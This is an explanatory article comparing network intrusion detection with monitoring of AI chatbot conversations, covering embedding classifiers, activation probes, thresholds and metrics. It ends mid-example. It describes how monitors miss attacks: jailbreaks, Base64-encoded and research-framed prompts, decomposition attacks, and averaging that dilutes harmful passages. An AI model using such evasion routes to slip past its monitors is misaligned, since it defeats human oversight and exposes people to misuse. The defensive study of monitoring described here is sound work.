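# What intrusion detection teaches about monitoring AI conversations

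## What is intrusion detection, and why compare it with monitoring conversations?

Intrusion detection means watching a computer or network for signs of attack. An intrusion detection system, or IDS, is software that reads records of activity, compares them with descriptions of known attacks or of normal use, and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Security staff have worked with such systems since the 1980s and have long experience with new attacks, false alarms and overworked analysts. More recently, companies that offer chatbots and AI agents have begun to run similar software on people's conversations with language models, flagging those in which someone appears to want help with, say, breaking into a server. Much of the experience from intrusion detection seems as if it should apply to monitoring conversations, though that depends on how alike the two problems are.

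### From accounting logs to alarms

Accounts of intrusion detection usually start with James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a consultant's study for a client whose large machines already logged who had used what. The logs were a by-product of accounting. Staff compiled them into weekly or monthly reports and sent these out for review, a few to security officers but most to data-processing personnel. The reports could reveal unauthorised access to a file, but Anderson's firm judged that audit records generally were rarely complete and almost never suited to what security officers needed. It proposed tools for security officers that would use the logs to work out what was normal for each user (the hours, session length, files and programs), so that anything outside the normal range could be examined.

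The study also ranked three sorts of insider by how hard they are to catch. The masquerader, the easiest, works under someone else's name and password. His activity comes on top of the real owner's, so it should show up as odd hours or unusual volume. The legitimate user who abuses his own access is harder to spot, because his records look like anyone's. If he only prints a few Snoopy calendars on the company's machine, no statistical method will find him, according to the study. The clandestine user is the hardest to catch, because he has taken control of the machine and can work below the level at which activity is logged. The ranking follows from the traces these users leave in the record, which is the only evidence a detector has.

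In 1987 Dorothy Denning turned the idea into a general design. Her model keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour, compares each new log entry with it, updates it and reports departures. The design did not depend on a particular machine or type of attack, and many later systems followed it. Others relied more on human expertise. *NADIR*, by Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues, describes a prototype at Los Alamos National Laboratory that summarised each user's week and checked the summary against rules from security experts, to supplement auditors' manual review of the logs.

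Early tools for detecting intrusions in network traffic are still in use. Martin Roesch wrote Snort in 1998, and Feng and Sakurai (2025) report in *Network Intrusion Detection* that Cisco builds it into its commercial firewalls. They also report that two other open-source systems, Suricata and Zeek, had new releases in 2025.

### What a detector can see

Intrusion detection systems differ first in their location. A network-based system monitors traffic at one point, usually the boundary between an organisation and the internet. A host-based system runs on a single machine and monitors its logs, running programs, file access and configuration changes. According to *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, organisations mostly put host-based systems on critical machines such as public servers, and most environments need both kinds.

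Each position has weaknesses. CS 161's *Intrusion Detection*, a chapter in the textbook for a Berkeley security course, gives the example of a network detector that looks for the text "/etc/passwd", the name of a file that lists the accounts on a Unix machine. An attacker can write the same characters as numeric codes, so that the detector finds no match but the web server decodes the request and the attack succeeds. Encryption is a bigger problem, because the detector cannot read most web traffic unless the organisation hands over its keys. A host-based system largely avoids both problems because it sees the data after decryption and can check how the machine interprets it, but somebody has to install and maintain it on every machine.

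Intrusion detectors also differ in how closely they inspect traffic. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes inspecting whole packets, including their contents, from inspecting flows, which summarize who exchanged how much data with whom and when. Flows are far smaller and reveal less private information, but they do not show a malicious instruction inside a packet.

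Strictly speaking, an IDS only reports, while an intrusion *prevention* system can also cut the connection, block the account or remove the dangerous part of a message, such as an infected attachment.

### Signatures and anomalies

Signature detection flags activity that matches a description of a known attack. Older papers call it misuse detection, which could be confused here with detecting AI misuse. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) gives the example of an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named "freepics.exe", both signs of a known piece of malware. A system can check for them with a simple string comparison. The method is fast and works well on attacks that have already been seen and described, but if the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe", the signature no longer matches. Somebody has to keep the list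 of signatures up to date, and an attack that nobody has described yet will usually go undetected.

Anomaly detection flags activity that differs from a learned profile of normal use. The system builds this profile by monitoring ordinary activity for a training period, typically days or weeks. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a network on which web browsing takes up 13% of the bandwidth during working hours; a much larger share would set off an alarm. The main attraction of this method is that it can detect attacks nobody has seen before. But it can also flag harmless activity that happens to be unusual. A maintenance job that moves large files once a month may not run during the training period and may then trigger an alarm the first time it does, and an analyst may struggle to work out why. People have long argued over which of the two styles of detection is better, and most products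 combine them.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Many detectors, and nearly all recent ones that use machine learning, give each item a score. The operator picks a threshold, and every item that scores above it raises an alarm. In a hypothetical example, a monitor reads 10,000 conversations in a day, of which 100 are real attempts at misuse.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
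| Misuse | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

The detection rate, also called the true positive rate, is the share of real attacks that the monitor flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of *harmless* items that the monitor flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. It depends on both of these rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are attacks.

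A lower threshold catches more attacks but also disturbs more innocent people. A detector that always sounds the alarm misses nothing, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. The usual practice is to fix the false positive rate and then measure the detection rate. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The operator chooses a budget α for false positives, runs the detector on a set of harmless items, and sets the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of their scores. With a budget of 1% and 1,000 harmless prompts, about ten will score above the threshold.

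Researchers often prefer a measure that does not depend on any one threshold. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, where the curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. AUROC equals the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless item, so 1.0 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. For example, if three attacks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless items score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs of one attack and one harmless item. The AUROC is therefore 10/12, or about 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, this detector catches two of the three attacks and flags one of the four harmless items. With a threshold of 0.8, it catches one attack and flags no harmless items. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds because it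 depends only on how the items are ranked. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks of a particular kind at the strict threshold that a real service needs, as Tehabsim and colleagues warn.

It also matters whether one counts passages or whole conversations. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that their monitor detects 93.1% of harmful passages in a test set, where each passage is a part of a conversation that covers one request, action or explanation. They use a threshold that flags at most 5% of whole harmless conversations in a validation set.

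### What a conversation monitor is for

A publicly available language model usually has two layers of protection. The first is its training, which teaches it to refuse certain requests. This layer is brittle, and people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help it has learned to refuse. The second is a conversation monitor, a separate system that reads the interaction and flags anything harmful (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*). The monitor may be a text monitor, which is a second language model that reads the exchange and judges it, or an activation probe, which is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model in use. It may also classify an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text.

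The company that serves the model normally runs the monitor. A firm that builds an application on someone else's model can also run one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that such firms should, as security teams already do for ordinary software after release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Safeguards Team for monitoring. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two pillars, automatic detection and reports from users.

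After an alarm, the operator's mildest option is to queue the conversation for a person to read. Pramod and colleagues treat the alarm threshold as adjustable, so that the number of alarms can match the reviewers' capacity. The operator can also block the reply, steer the model towards a safe one while it is still writing, or, more severely, act against the account. Anthropic's usage policy, as preserved in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, allows the company to slow down, suspend or end a user's access, and to block or change the model's output. The company also issues warnings.

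Timing matters more when the model is an agent that can send emails and run programs. In one example from Pramod and colleagues, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would stop the agent's work when nothing harmful had happened yet, while a flag at message 71 would come after the data was gone.

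### Where the two problems are alike

Attacks are rare in both settings. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson assumed a small site that produced a million log records a day and had at most two attempted intrusions, each affecting about ten records. At most about 20 of the million records would therefore involve an attempted intrusion. He estimated these numbers because real ones were hard to get. They shouldn't be applied to chatbots, but Pramod and colleagues also start from the premise that misuse is rare in the real world, though not in a benchmark designed to study it.

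Attackers also adapt. Anderson's firm described a contest of measure and countermeasure with endless variations, and Scarfone and Mell's guide treats it as routine for attackers to evade detection by changing how an attack looks while keeping its effect. For chatbots, *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) gives the example of attackers who switch to adversarial suffixes, strings of text that break down a model's refusals. These suffixes are quite different from the jailbreaks in the study's own data.

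A detector can do harm both by raising false alarms and by missing attacks. CS 161 compares it to a fire alarm, where a false alarm wastes an hour of the fire brigade's time and a missed fire burns the building down. The two errors are closer in severity for a conversation monitor. A missed attack may do irreversible damage, but Alfano and colleagues point out that a service which blocks too many conversations becomes unusable. False alarms can also lead to wrongful bans. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, along with 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals. The reversals give at best a minimum for the number of wrongful bans, since many people who lose an account by mistake will never appeal. The total number of bans, which Anthropic (2026) put at 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, doesn't measure misuse either, because the company also acts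 against accounts for breaches of its terms of service and for use from unsupported regions.

Both kinds of monitoring also intrude on people who have done nothing wrong. Rimmer and colleagues list invasion of privacy as a basic limit of packet inspection, because the system reads and may store harmless users' data along with the rest. A conversation monitor likewise reads and may store whatever people tell a chatbot. A network operator can intrude less by looking only at flow summaries. A chatbot company could look only at the timing and volume of requests, but it would probably lose more evidence than the network operator, because most of the evidence is in the words.

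### Where they differ

The most obvious difference is that the input is language. Network protocols have formal rules, and a known attack often must contain a particular string or sequence. A request in English can be worded in any number of ways. Zhang and colleagues contrast ordinary software, in which faults tend to show explicit symptoms, with language models, in which threats are implicit and depend on context. In one of their examples, a would-be burglar avoids every suspicious term by asking for a scene in a novel where a character gets into a locked room without the key. The contrast can be exaggerated, since Anderson's masquerader left no telltale string either, but rewording a request takes almost no effort.

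The provider is also better placed than most network defenders. Every conversation with its service passes through its own computers in readable form, so encryption does not hide the content. The provider can also change a monitor once for all its users, while the makers of Snort and similar tools have to send new signatures to many separate networks. Feng and Sakurai list late updates among the standing weaknesses of that approach. Anthropic states that it regularly updates its classifiers according to how people use its models in practice. However, a provider cannot see what its users ask a competitor's model or a model running on their own machines.

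An AI provider also has more control over the target. A company that buys an IDS mostly uses it to guard software that other people wrote, while an AI provider trains the model that is under attack and can retrain it to refuse what the monitor keeps finding. The provider can read the model's activations, as Alfano and colleagues do, which resembles host-based detection but looks further inside the target. It can also test a suspicious prompt on the model. The monitoring scheme in *JailbreaksOverTime* combines a suspected jailbreak with ten different harmful requests and checks whether the model reliably complies. The scheme ignores attempts that the model already resists, on the reasoning that these do little harm.

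Finally, harm in a conversation often depends on purpose. Alfano and colleagues divide the cyber techniques in their training data into three groups: those that are always harmless, such as writing a patch; those that are always harmful, such as stealing credentials; and those that are harmful only when the aim is, such as penetration testing and network scanning. Intrusion detection has a similar problem with legitimate users who abuse their access. But an employer can look up what an employee's job allows, whereas a chatbot company often knows little about a user beyond what the user has typed. The purpose may also not be visible in any single message. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. Pramod and colleagues' benchmark contains 582 such goals, each split into three to thirteen pieces, none of which is enough to reach the goal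 alone.

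## How does an embedding-based conversation monitor work?

An embedding-based monitor splits a conversation into pieces and turns each piece into a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. It scores each vector by the direction of the arrow rather than by looking for particular words in the text. It combines the scores as the conversation goes on and raises an alarm if the result passes a threshold. An activation probe follows much the same steps, but it takes its vectors from the model that is answering the user.

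### Splitting the conversation

Embedding models accept only a limited number of tokens at once, which are the words and parts of words that language models process. Of the four embedding models tested in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2025), two accept up to 512 tokens, one 4,096 and one 8,192. The agent sessions in the test set of Alfano and colleagues have a median length of about 19,200 tokens, so at least half of them would not fit into any of the four. The monitor therefore has to cut long sessions into pieces. The obvious place to cut is at the end of each message, but it could also cut after a fixed number of tokens or where the user changes the subject.

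The monitor may also have to decode the text first. Base64 is a standard way of writing any data as a string of letters and digits. Many language models can read it, but an embedding model may place an encoded request close to harmless text. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that first finds and decodes such strings. In one test, it caught all 100 encoded harmful prompts, but only 7% of them with the decoding step off. As with the "/etc/passwd" problem in network monitoring, the solution is for the detector to interpret the data the way the target will.

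### From text to a vector

An embedding model is a neural network that first produces one vector for each token. These vectors depend on the surrounding words, so "apple" gets different numbers in a text about fruit and in a text about computers. To get one vector for the whole piece, many models simply take the average. If the n tokens have vectors h₁ to hₙ, the embedding is

e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

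Reflex-Guard uses a small model that produces vectors of 384 numbers. It then scales each vector to length 1, so the vectors differ only in direction.

The usual way to compare two directions is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the dot product, u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …, and |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, the result equals the dot product.

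Individual numbers in an embedding rarely mean anything. Directions in the embedding space are useful because developers train embedding models to place related texts close together, such as a question and its answer. This training need not take harm into account. A request to write a keylogger and a request to detect one share a topic and most of their vocabulary, so their embeddings may well be close.

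### Three ways to score a vector

The simplest rule measures closeness to stored attacks. The operator embeds a collection C of known attacks in advance, and the score of a new text x is its highest similarity to any of them:

s(x) = max cos(x, c) over all c in C

This is a form of signature detection that tolerates small changes in wording. Renaming a file defeats a string match on its name, but changing a few words in a jailbreak leaves its embedding pointing in roughly the same direction. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) stored 13,811 English attack prompts. With false positives limited to 1%, the rule caught 91.9% of the English attacks in a set made up mostly of well-known jailbreak templates, but only 3.3% in a more varied set of harmful prompts.

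Storing more attacks does not solve this. An extra entry in C can raise the maximum but never lower it, so at a fixed threshold a longer list flags more attacks and more harmless messages too. When Alanova and colleagues went from a quarter of their list to all of it, detection in one English test rose from 94.8% to 98.1%, while the false positive rate rose from 63% to 80%. (The threshold in that comparison was clearly much too low for real use.)

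The second rule is a classifier trained on examples of both attacks and harmless use. Its simplest form is logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds everything up together with a constant b, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

z = w · x + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not the embedding. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for most of the known attacks and close to 0 for most of the harmless examples. p can be read as the probability that the text is harmful only if the training data resemble the traffic. The classifier needs labelled examples of both kinds, but unlike a plain similarity score, it can learn which differences matter and ignore the rest.

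The third rule ignores attacks altogether and measures distance from harmless examples. If B is a collection of embedded harmless messages, a possible score is

a(x) = 1 − max cos(x, b) over all b in B

A message gets a high score if nothing in B, a collection of ordinary conversations, resembles it. This is anomaly detection, with B in place of a profile of bandwidth or working hours.

The rules can be combined. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) retrains the embedding model to move harmful and harmless prompts farther apart, then scores a new prompt by its distance to prototypes, or representative points. On two benchmarks, this method's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of that of a trained classifier using the same embeddings. On a third, the classifier was 1.76 points more accurate. The choice of rule may therefore matter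 less once the embeddings separate harmful from harmless text.

### The rules in two dimensions

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how the rules can disagree. Suppose all known harmless use lies at (1, 0) and the only stored attack lies at (0, 1). Two new messages arrive, one at (0.6, 0.8) and one at (−1, 0). All these vectors have length 1, so the dot product of any two is their cosine similarity. The first message has a similarity of 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 to the attack and 0.6 to harmless use. The second has a similarity of 0 to the attack and −1 to harmless use.

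| Rule | Score of (0.6, 0.8) | Score of (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the stored attack | 0.8 | 0 |
| Distance from harmless use | 0.4 | 2 |
| Classifier with w = (−5, 5), b = 0 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Classifier with w = (0, 10), b = −5 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The closeness rule, with a threshold of 0.7, flags only the message at (0.6, 0.8), while the distance rule, with a threshold of 0.5, flags only the one at (−1, 0). Lowering the distance rule's threshold to 0.3 would flag both, but no threshold makes it flag (0.6, 0.8) without also flagging (−1, 0), because (−1, 0) is farther from harmless use.

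The two classifiers fit the training data equally well, with both giving the harmless point a score of 0.007 and the stored attack 0.993. At a threshold of 0.5, they also both classify the message at (0.6, 0.8) as an attack. But one gives (−1, 0) the same score as the stored attack, while the other treats it as completely harmless. No training example was near (−1, 0), so the score there depends on where the dividing line happens to run. A classifier can therefore give a very confident score to a message unlike anything in its training data, even though that score is weak evidence of whether the message is an attack.

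The position of (−1, 0) shows only that the message is unusual, so it isn't obvious which verdict is right. The message might be a new kind of attack, or it might come from someone asking about sheep shearing in a language that the service rarely receives.

### What a single vector loses

The same picture shows why an attack is harder to detect in a long text. Suppose a text has ten parts of equal length, nine with the vector (1, 0) and one with the vector (0, 1). Their average is (0.9, 0.1), which has a similarity of only 0.11 to the stored attack, although a tenth of the text matches that attack exactly. If the monitor scores the parts separately, the matching part gets a similarity of 1. A real embedding model is less crude than this, because each token's vector already depends on its context, but averaging still dilutes the attack.

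*Lost in a Single Vector* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in document search. In one test, a long document contained a short decisive passage, and the search succeeded if it ranked that document first. At 4,000 tokens, using one vector for the whole document worked as well as splitting it into pieces. At 32,000 tokens, the single vector succeeded in 8% of cases, while pieces of 512 or 1,024 tokens succeeded in more than 64%. The embedding model could process the whole document, so its length limit did not cause the drop.

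Lyu and colleagues averaged the vectors of the pieces into one before searching, and this still worked much better than embedding everything at once. A monitor probably needs to keep the vectors separate, because an attack has to score above a fixed threshold to be flagged, while the right document in a search only has to score slightly higher than the others.

Pieces can also be too small. With 128 tokens each, the average result across all search tests was slightly worse than with no splitting (61.2 against 63.4), while 1,024 tokens gave 81.9. *Improving Long-Context Retrieval with Multi-Prefix Embedding* (2026) points out that a system that scores fixed-size pieces independently and keeps the highest score loses the context that runs across them. This is a serious gap for a monitor, because every piece of a decomposition attack may score low even if the monitor scores each one accurately.

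### Combining scores and setting the threshold

After scoring each piece, the monitor must turn the scores into one decision about the conversation. Taking the highest score is simple and catches a single bad passage, but it makes false alarms more likely in long conversations. If each harmless piece had an independent 0.1% chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless conversation of 100 pieces would have an almost 10% chance of causing a false alarm. Alfano and colleagues therefore calibrate their monitor on whole conversations.

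Averaging over time makes the monitor less jumpy. *AERIC* (2026), which monitors a model's activations for harmful dialogue, uses an exponential moving average:

mₜ = λgₜ + (1 − λ)mₜ₋₁

Here gₜ is the new score, mₜ₋₁ is the previous average, and λ is 0.3. If the average is 0, a single score of 1 raises it to 0.3, and further scores of 0 bring it down to 0.21 and then 0.147. Two scores of 1 in a row raise it to 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor would therefore ignore a single spike but respond to two in a row. Averaging also delays detection, and a brief harmful request in an otherwise innocent conversation may never raise the average to the threshold.

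Another approach measures how far a conversation has moved from the user's original purpose. After each turn, *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calculates the distance between an embedding of the purpose the user declared at the start and an embedding of a summary of the conversation. People change the subject for many innocent reasons, and the design treats this distance as a weak signal that cannot trigger action by itself. It combines the distance with two other signals in a session score, one for accumulated information and one for the model's growing compliance.

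The last part is the threshold, and Reflex-Guard shows how much can depend on it. Besides encoded prompts, Ahmed and colleagues tested 60 prompts from an attack called DrAttack, which hides a harmful request inside a harmless-looking frame such as a research scenario. At the default threshold of 0.25, the monitor caught none of them. It caught all 60 at 0.03, only 75% at 0.04, and none at 0.07. The attack prompts' scores clustered in a narrow, very low range.

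Ahmed and colleagues suggest using the lower threshold when a prompt shows signs of this attack, and report that it produced no false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts. That is hard to believe, because the same classifier had a precision of 95.2% at a threshold of 0.25. About one alarm in twenty was already false at that threshold, and lowering it cannot remove alarms.

### Classifiers on ready-made embeddings

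Early embedding classifiers used an existing embedding model unchanged and trained only the scoring step. Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, collected 467,057 prompts, of which about 24% were malicious. Prompt injection means slipping instructions into a model's input to override those of the application's developer. Their best classifier was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each classify a vector through yes-or-no tests on its numbers and then vote. With embeddings from OpenAI, it reached an AUROC of 0.764, against 0.637 for logistic regression. Ayub and Majumdar also plotted the embeddings in two dimensions and found no clear boundary between malicious and harmless prompts.

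They also report a precision of 0.867 and a recall (detection rate) of 0.870, which look better than the AUROC. These figures probably do not refer to attacks alone, because in the same comparison a detector with an AUROC of exactly 0.5, no better than chance, still had a precision of 0.76, about the share of harmless prompts in the data.

Galinkin and Sablotny compared a random forest with a database of prompts on the same test set. Their data contained 17,085 prompts, including 1,580 known jailbreaks. The database held both harmless prompts and jailbreaks, and each new prompt took the label of its nearest neighbour.

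| | False positive rate | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.9% | 21.9% |
| Nearest stored prompt | 3.1% | 12.0% |

The forest raised fewer false alarms than the other method but missed more attacks. Each method used a different embedding model, the one that worked best with it. Galinkin and Sablotny preferred the forest because it did better on F1, which combines precision and detection rate.

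Reflex-Guard is a more recent version of the same idea. Ahmed and colleagues trained seven kinds of classifier on 13,000 harmful and 13,000 harmless prompts. At the default threshold, logistic regression detected 94.7% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged about 5.4% of harmless ones. The best classifier, which builds many small decision trees one after another, reached 95.9%. Its main advantage was speed. Computing the embedding took about 35 milliseconds, and the fastest classifiers added less than 3. Ahmed and colleagues report a delay of 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, a text monitor from Meta, but they took that figure from earlier work instead of running both systems on the same hardware.

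In *Reflex-Guard*, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.984, against 0.637 in Ayub and Majumdar's study. Differences in the data probably explain much of this gap, and a better embedding model is unlikely to account for it. Nearly all of Ayub and Majumdar's prompts, both malicious and harmless, came from a single collection. In *Reflex-Guard*, the harmless prompts all came from one collection and the harmful ones from others, so a classifier could score well partly by telling the collections apart. That would not help it classify prompts from other sources. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), one public detector flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts from outside its training data.

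Embedding classifiers can also be useful without blocking anything. OpenAI describes a method, LASER, that combines logistic classifiers over embeddings with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth examining in a safety evaluation. A false positive there wastes some computing time but does not interrupt a user.

### Reading the model's own activations

An embedding monitor needs a second neural network to produce its vectors. A text monitor needs one too, usually a much larger one, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of the service. But the model that answers the user already produces vectors. It processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. An activation probe reads these numbers.

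The simplest probe is the logistic formula above, with an activation vector in place of the embedding. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that such linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, and added almost no computation. The main drawback is that a probe works only with the model it was trained on and requires access to that model's internals. A firm that uses a model through another company's service can compute embeddings of the text, but it generally cannot read the activations.

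Iris Cyber Probe, which Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI published in November 2026, is a more elaborate probe that monitors the company's language model, Beam, for cyber misuse. For every token, it takes the 5,120 numbers that enter one of Beam's middle layers and condenses them into 64 features. These go into a memory of 128 numbers, from which a logistic formula computes a score. The probe has about 350,000 adjustable numbers, compared with Beam's 501 billion.

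The memory is what engineers call a recurrent state, and it works like a more flexible moving average. Iris uses a design called minGRU, which updates the memory u at each token according to

uₜ = (1 − gₜ)uₜ₋₁ + gₜũₜ

where ũₜ is new content computed from the current token. In *AERIC*'s formula the weight λ is always 0.3. Here the network computes the weight gₜ afresh at each token, separately for each of the 128 numbers. It can therefore keep something from early in the conversation for a long time and overwrite other things at once. The cost per token stays the same however long the conversation gets. A similar probe without any memory detected 83.3% of harmful passages at the setting at which Iris detected 93.1%, though it also flagged slightly fewer harmless ones.

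A probe that scores every token needs training labels that show where in a conversation the harm occurs. In a harmful conversation, the user's request might count as harmful, the model's refusal as harmless, and a later slip by the model as harmful. Alfano and colleagues had a language model divide each conversation into passages and answer a series of questions about each one under a policy on cyber misuse. They labelled a passage only if all the remaining answers led to the same verdict. This produced over a million labelled passages for training.

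To test whether labeling individual passages was worthwhile, they trained otherwise identical probes with one label per conversation. They compared the probes by an AUROC that covers only false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that chance is 0.5. Passage labels were better for finding harmful requests, scoring 0.900 against 0.641. Conversation labels were slightly better for detecting whether a conversation contained any harm, scoring 0.958 against 0.947. The best way to label therefore depends on what happens after the alarm. Conversation labels are enough if a human reviewer will read the whole conversation, but a system that steers the model mid-reply has to locate the harm, which favors passage labels.

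### How the probe compares with a text monitor

Alfano and colleagues compared Iris with three text monitors, including one built on Kimi K3, a large general-purpose language model. They set the thresholds so that the monitors flagged at most 5%, or at most 1%, of harmless conversations in a validation set, then ran the monitors on a separate test set.

| | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 text monitor |
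|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages detected, 5% setting | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged, 5% setting | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful passages detected, 1% setting | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged, 1% setting | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmful conversations detected, 5% setting | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged, 5% setting | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe is far better at finding harmful passages, but only slightly better at identifying which conversations contain them. It also flags more harmless passages, so the 20-point gap somewhat overstates its lead, but it is still clearly ahead at equal false positive rates. Most of the extra flags are in conversations that do contain harm, where the probe flagged 21% of the harmless passages, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless conversations. Alfano and colleagues checked some of the flagged passages by hand and many appeared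 to be harmful, which suggests that some labels were wrong.

In one test example, a user tells an agent to overwrite a billing database with random bytes so that nobody can recover the original, and presents this as routine offboarding. Iris flagged both the request and the agent's attempt to carry it out. The Kimi K3 monitor scored the request 55 out of 100, below its flagging threshold of 63.

The test favours the probe in one respect. The probe had a million examples of the judgements it had to reproduce, because the same procedure labelled the training and test data. The text monitors had only a written policy and one attempt at each passage. The results therefore show that a small specialised probe can beat a large general model when the probe has plenty of training data for the task, but not that activations contain more evidence than the text.

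Iris, which had learned mostly from long agent sessions, did worse than the text monitors at low false positive rates on single requests outside a longer conversation. Alfano and colleagues gave the monitors 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests from a public cybersecurity test. At the 1% false positive setting, Iris detected 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 15 of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 detected 57.6% and flagged one harmless request. Measured over the whole range of false positive rates up to 10%, all three text monitors outperformed Iris.

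The monitor's alarms do not always come in time. Of 2,828 harmful conversations in the main test, 279 triggered their first alarm before the first harmful passage, 1,586 during it, and 795 after it. The other 168 triggered no alarm. A late alarm may still be good enough for later review.

The probe did well against recorded jailbreaks. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks from an automated attacker that had succeeded in 8.27% of its attempts against Beam. With Iris at the 5% setting, the share that both succeeded and escaped detection fell to 0.56%. However, the attacker got no feedback from the probe, so it couldn't adapt.

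The probe required a little extra computation. With 64 simultaneous users and Beam running on four GPUs (the chips that run the model), the probe reduced total output by only 0.6% when it had a fifth GPU to itself. Output per GPU fell by about 20%, because five chips now did roughly the work of four. When the probe shared one of the original four GPUs, total output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Reading every passage with a large language model requires far more computation. Operators who also want a text monitor's judgement can reserve it for conversations flagged by a first stage that uses less computation, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) does.

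## Should a monitor look for known attacks or for unusual behaviour?

Over decades of work on intrusion detection, researchers have written a great deal about anomaly detection, which looks for unusual behaviour, while companies have mostly relied on signatures of known attacks. Sommer and Paxson (2010) gave the best-known explanation for this gap in *Outside the Closed World*. They argued that machine learning is better suited to finding variants of known attacks than to finding entirely new ones. Whether the argument also holds for conversations depends partly on how much pretrained embeddings help, since nothing comparable existed in 2010.

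### Writing a signature

Stultz (2024), in *Talos launching new machine learning-based exploit detection engine*, describes how analysts write signatures for Snort. They take a newly discovered vulnerability apart, work out what an attack must contain to trigger it, and write a rule that matches that content. A simple rule against the theft of a Unix password file might look like this:

`alert tcp any any -> $HOME_NET 80 (msg:"Request for password file"; content:"/etc/passwd"; sid:1000001;)`

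Snort raises an alert if data from any address and port goes to port 80 on one of the site's own machines and contains the text "/etc/passwd". Port 80 is the usual port for unencrypted web traffic. The analyst sees the message after `msg`, and `sid` is the rule's number.

An alarm from this rule is easy to check, because the analyst can look up the rule and find the matching text in the traffic. According to Stultz, well-written rules can have few or no false positives. This one could be more precise, since it would also flag a forum post about how Unix stores its accounts. Snort lets a rule search only the field of a request that the vulnerable program mishandles.

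A more precise rule covers fewer attacks. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that vendors also write generic rules with loose conditions to catch variants and new attacks, and that these rules inevitably risk false alarms. Attackers also have time to exploit a vulnerability after it is disclosed and before every customer has received a signature for it.

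### Learning what is normal

The best-known early detector of unusual behaviour took the immune system as its model. Immune cells can respond to a germ the body has never met because they distinguish the body's own material from everything else. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) looked for a similar way to recognise a program's normal behaviour. They chose system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, for example to open or read a file. The full sequence of calls in a long run of a complex program has probably never been recorded before, but the order of calls over a short stretch is very stable because the program's code rarely changes.

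Their method records which calls follow which, and at what distance. They give this example of normal behaviour:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

Looking up to three places ahead of each call produces a small database:

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
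| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |
| close | | | |

Now suppose the program runs again and the fourth call is "open" instead of "mmap":

open, read, mmap, open, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

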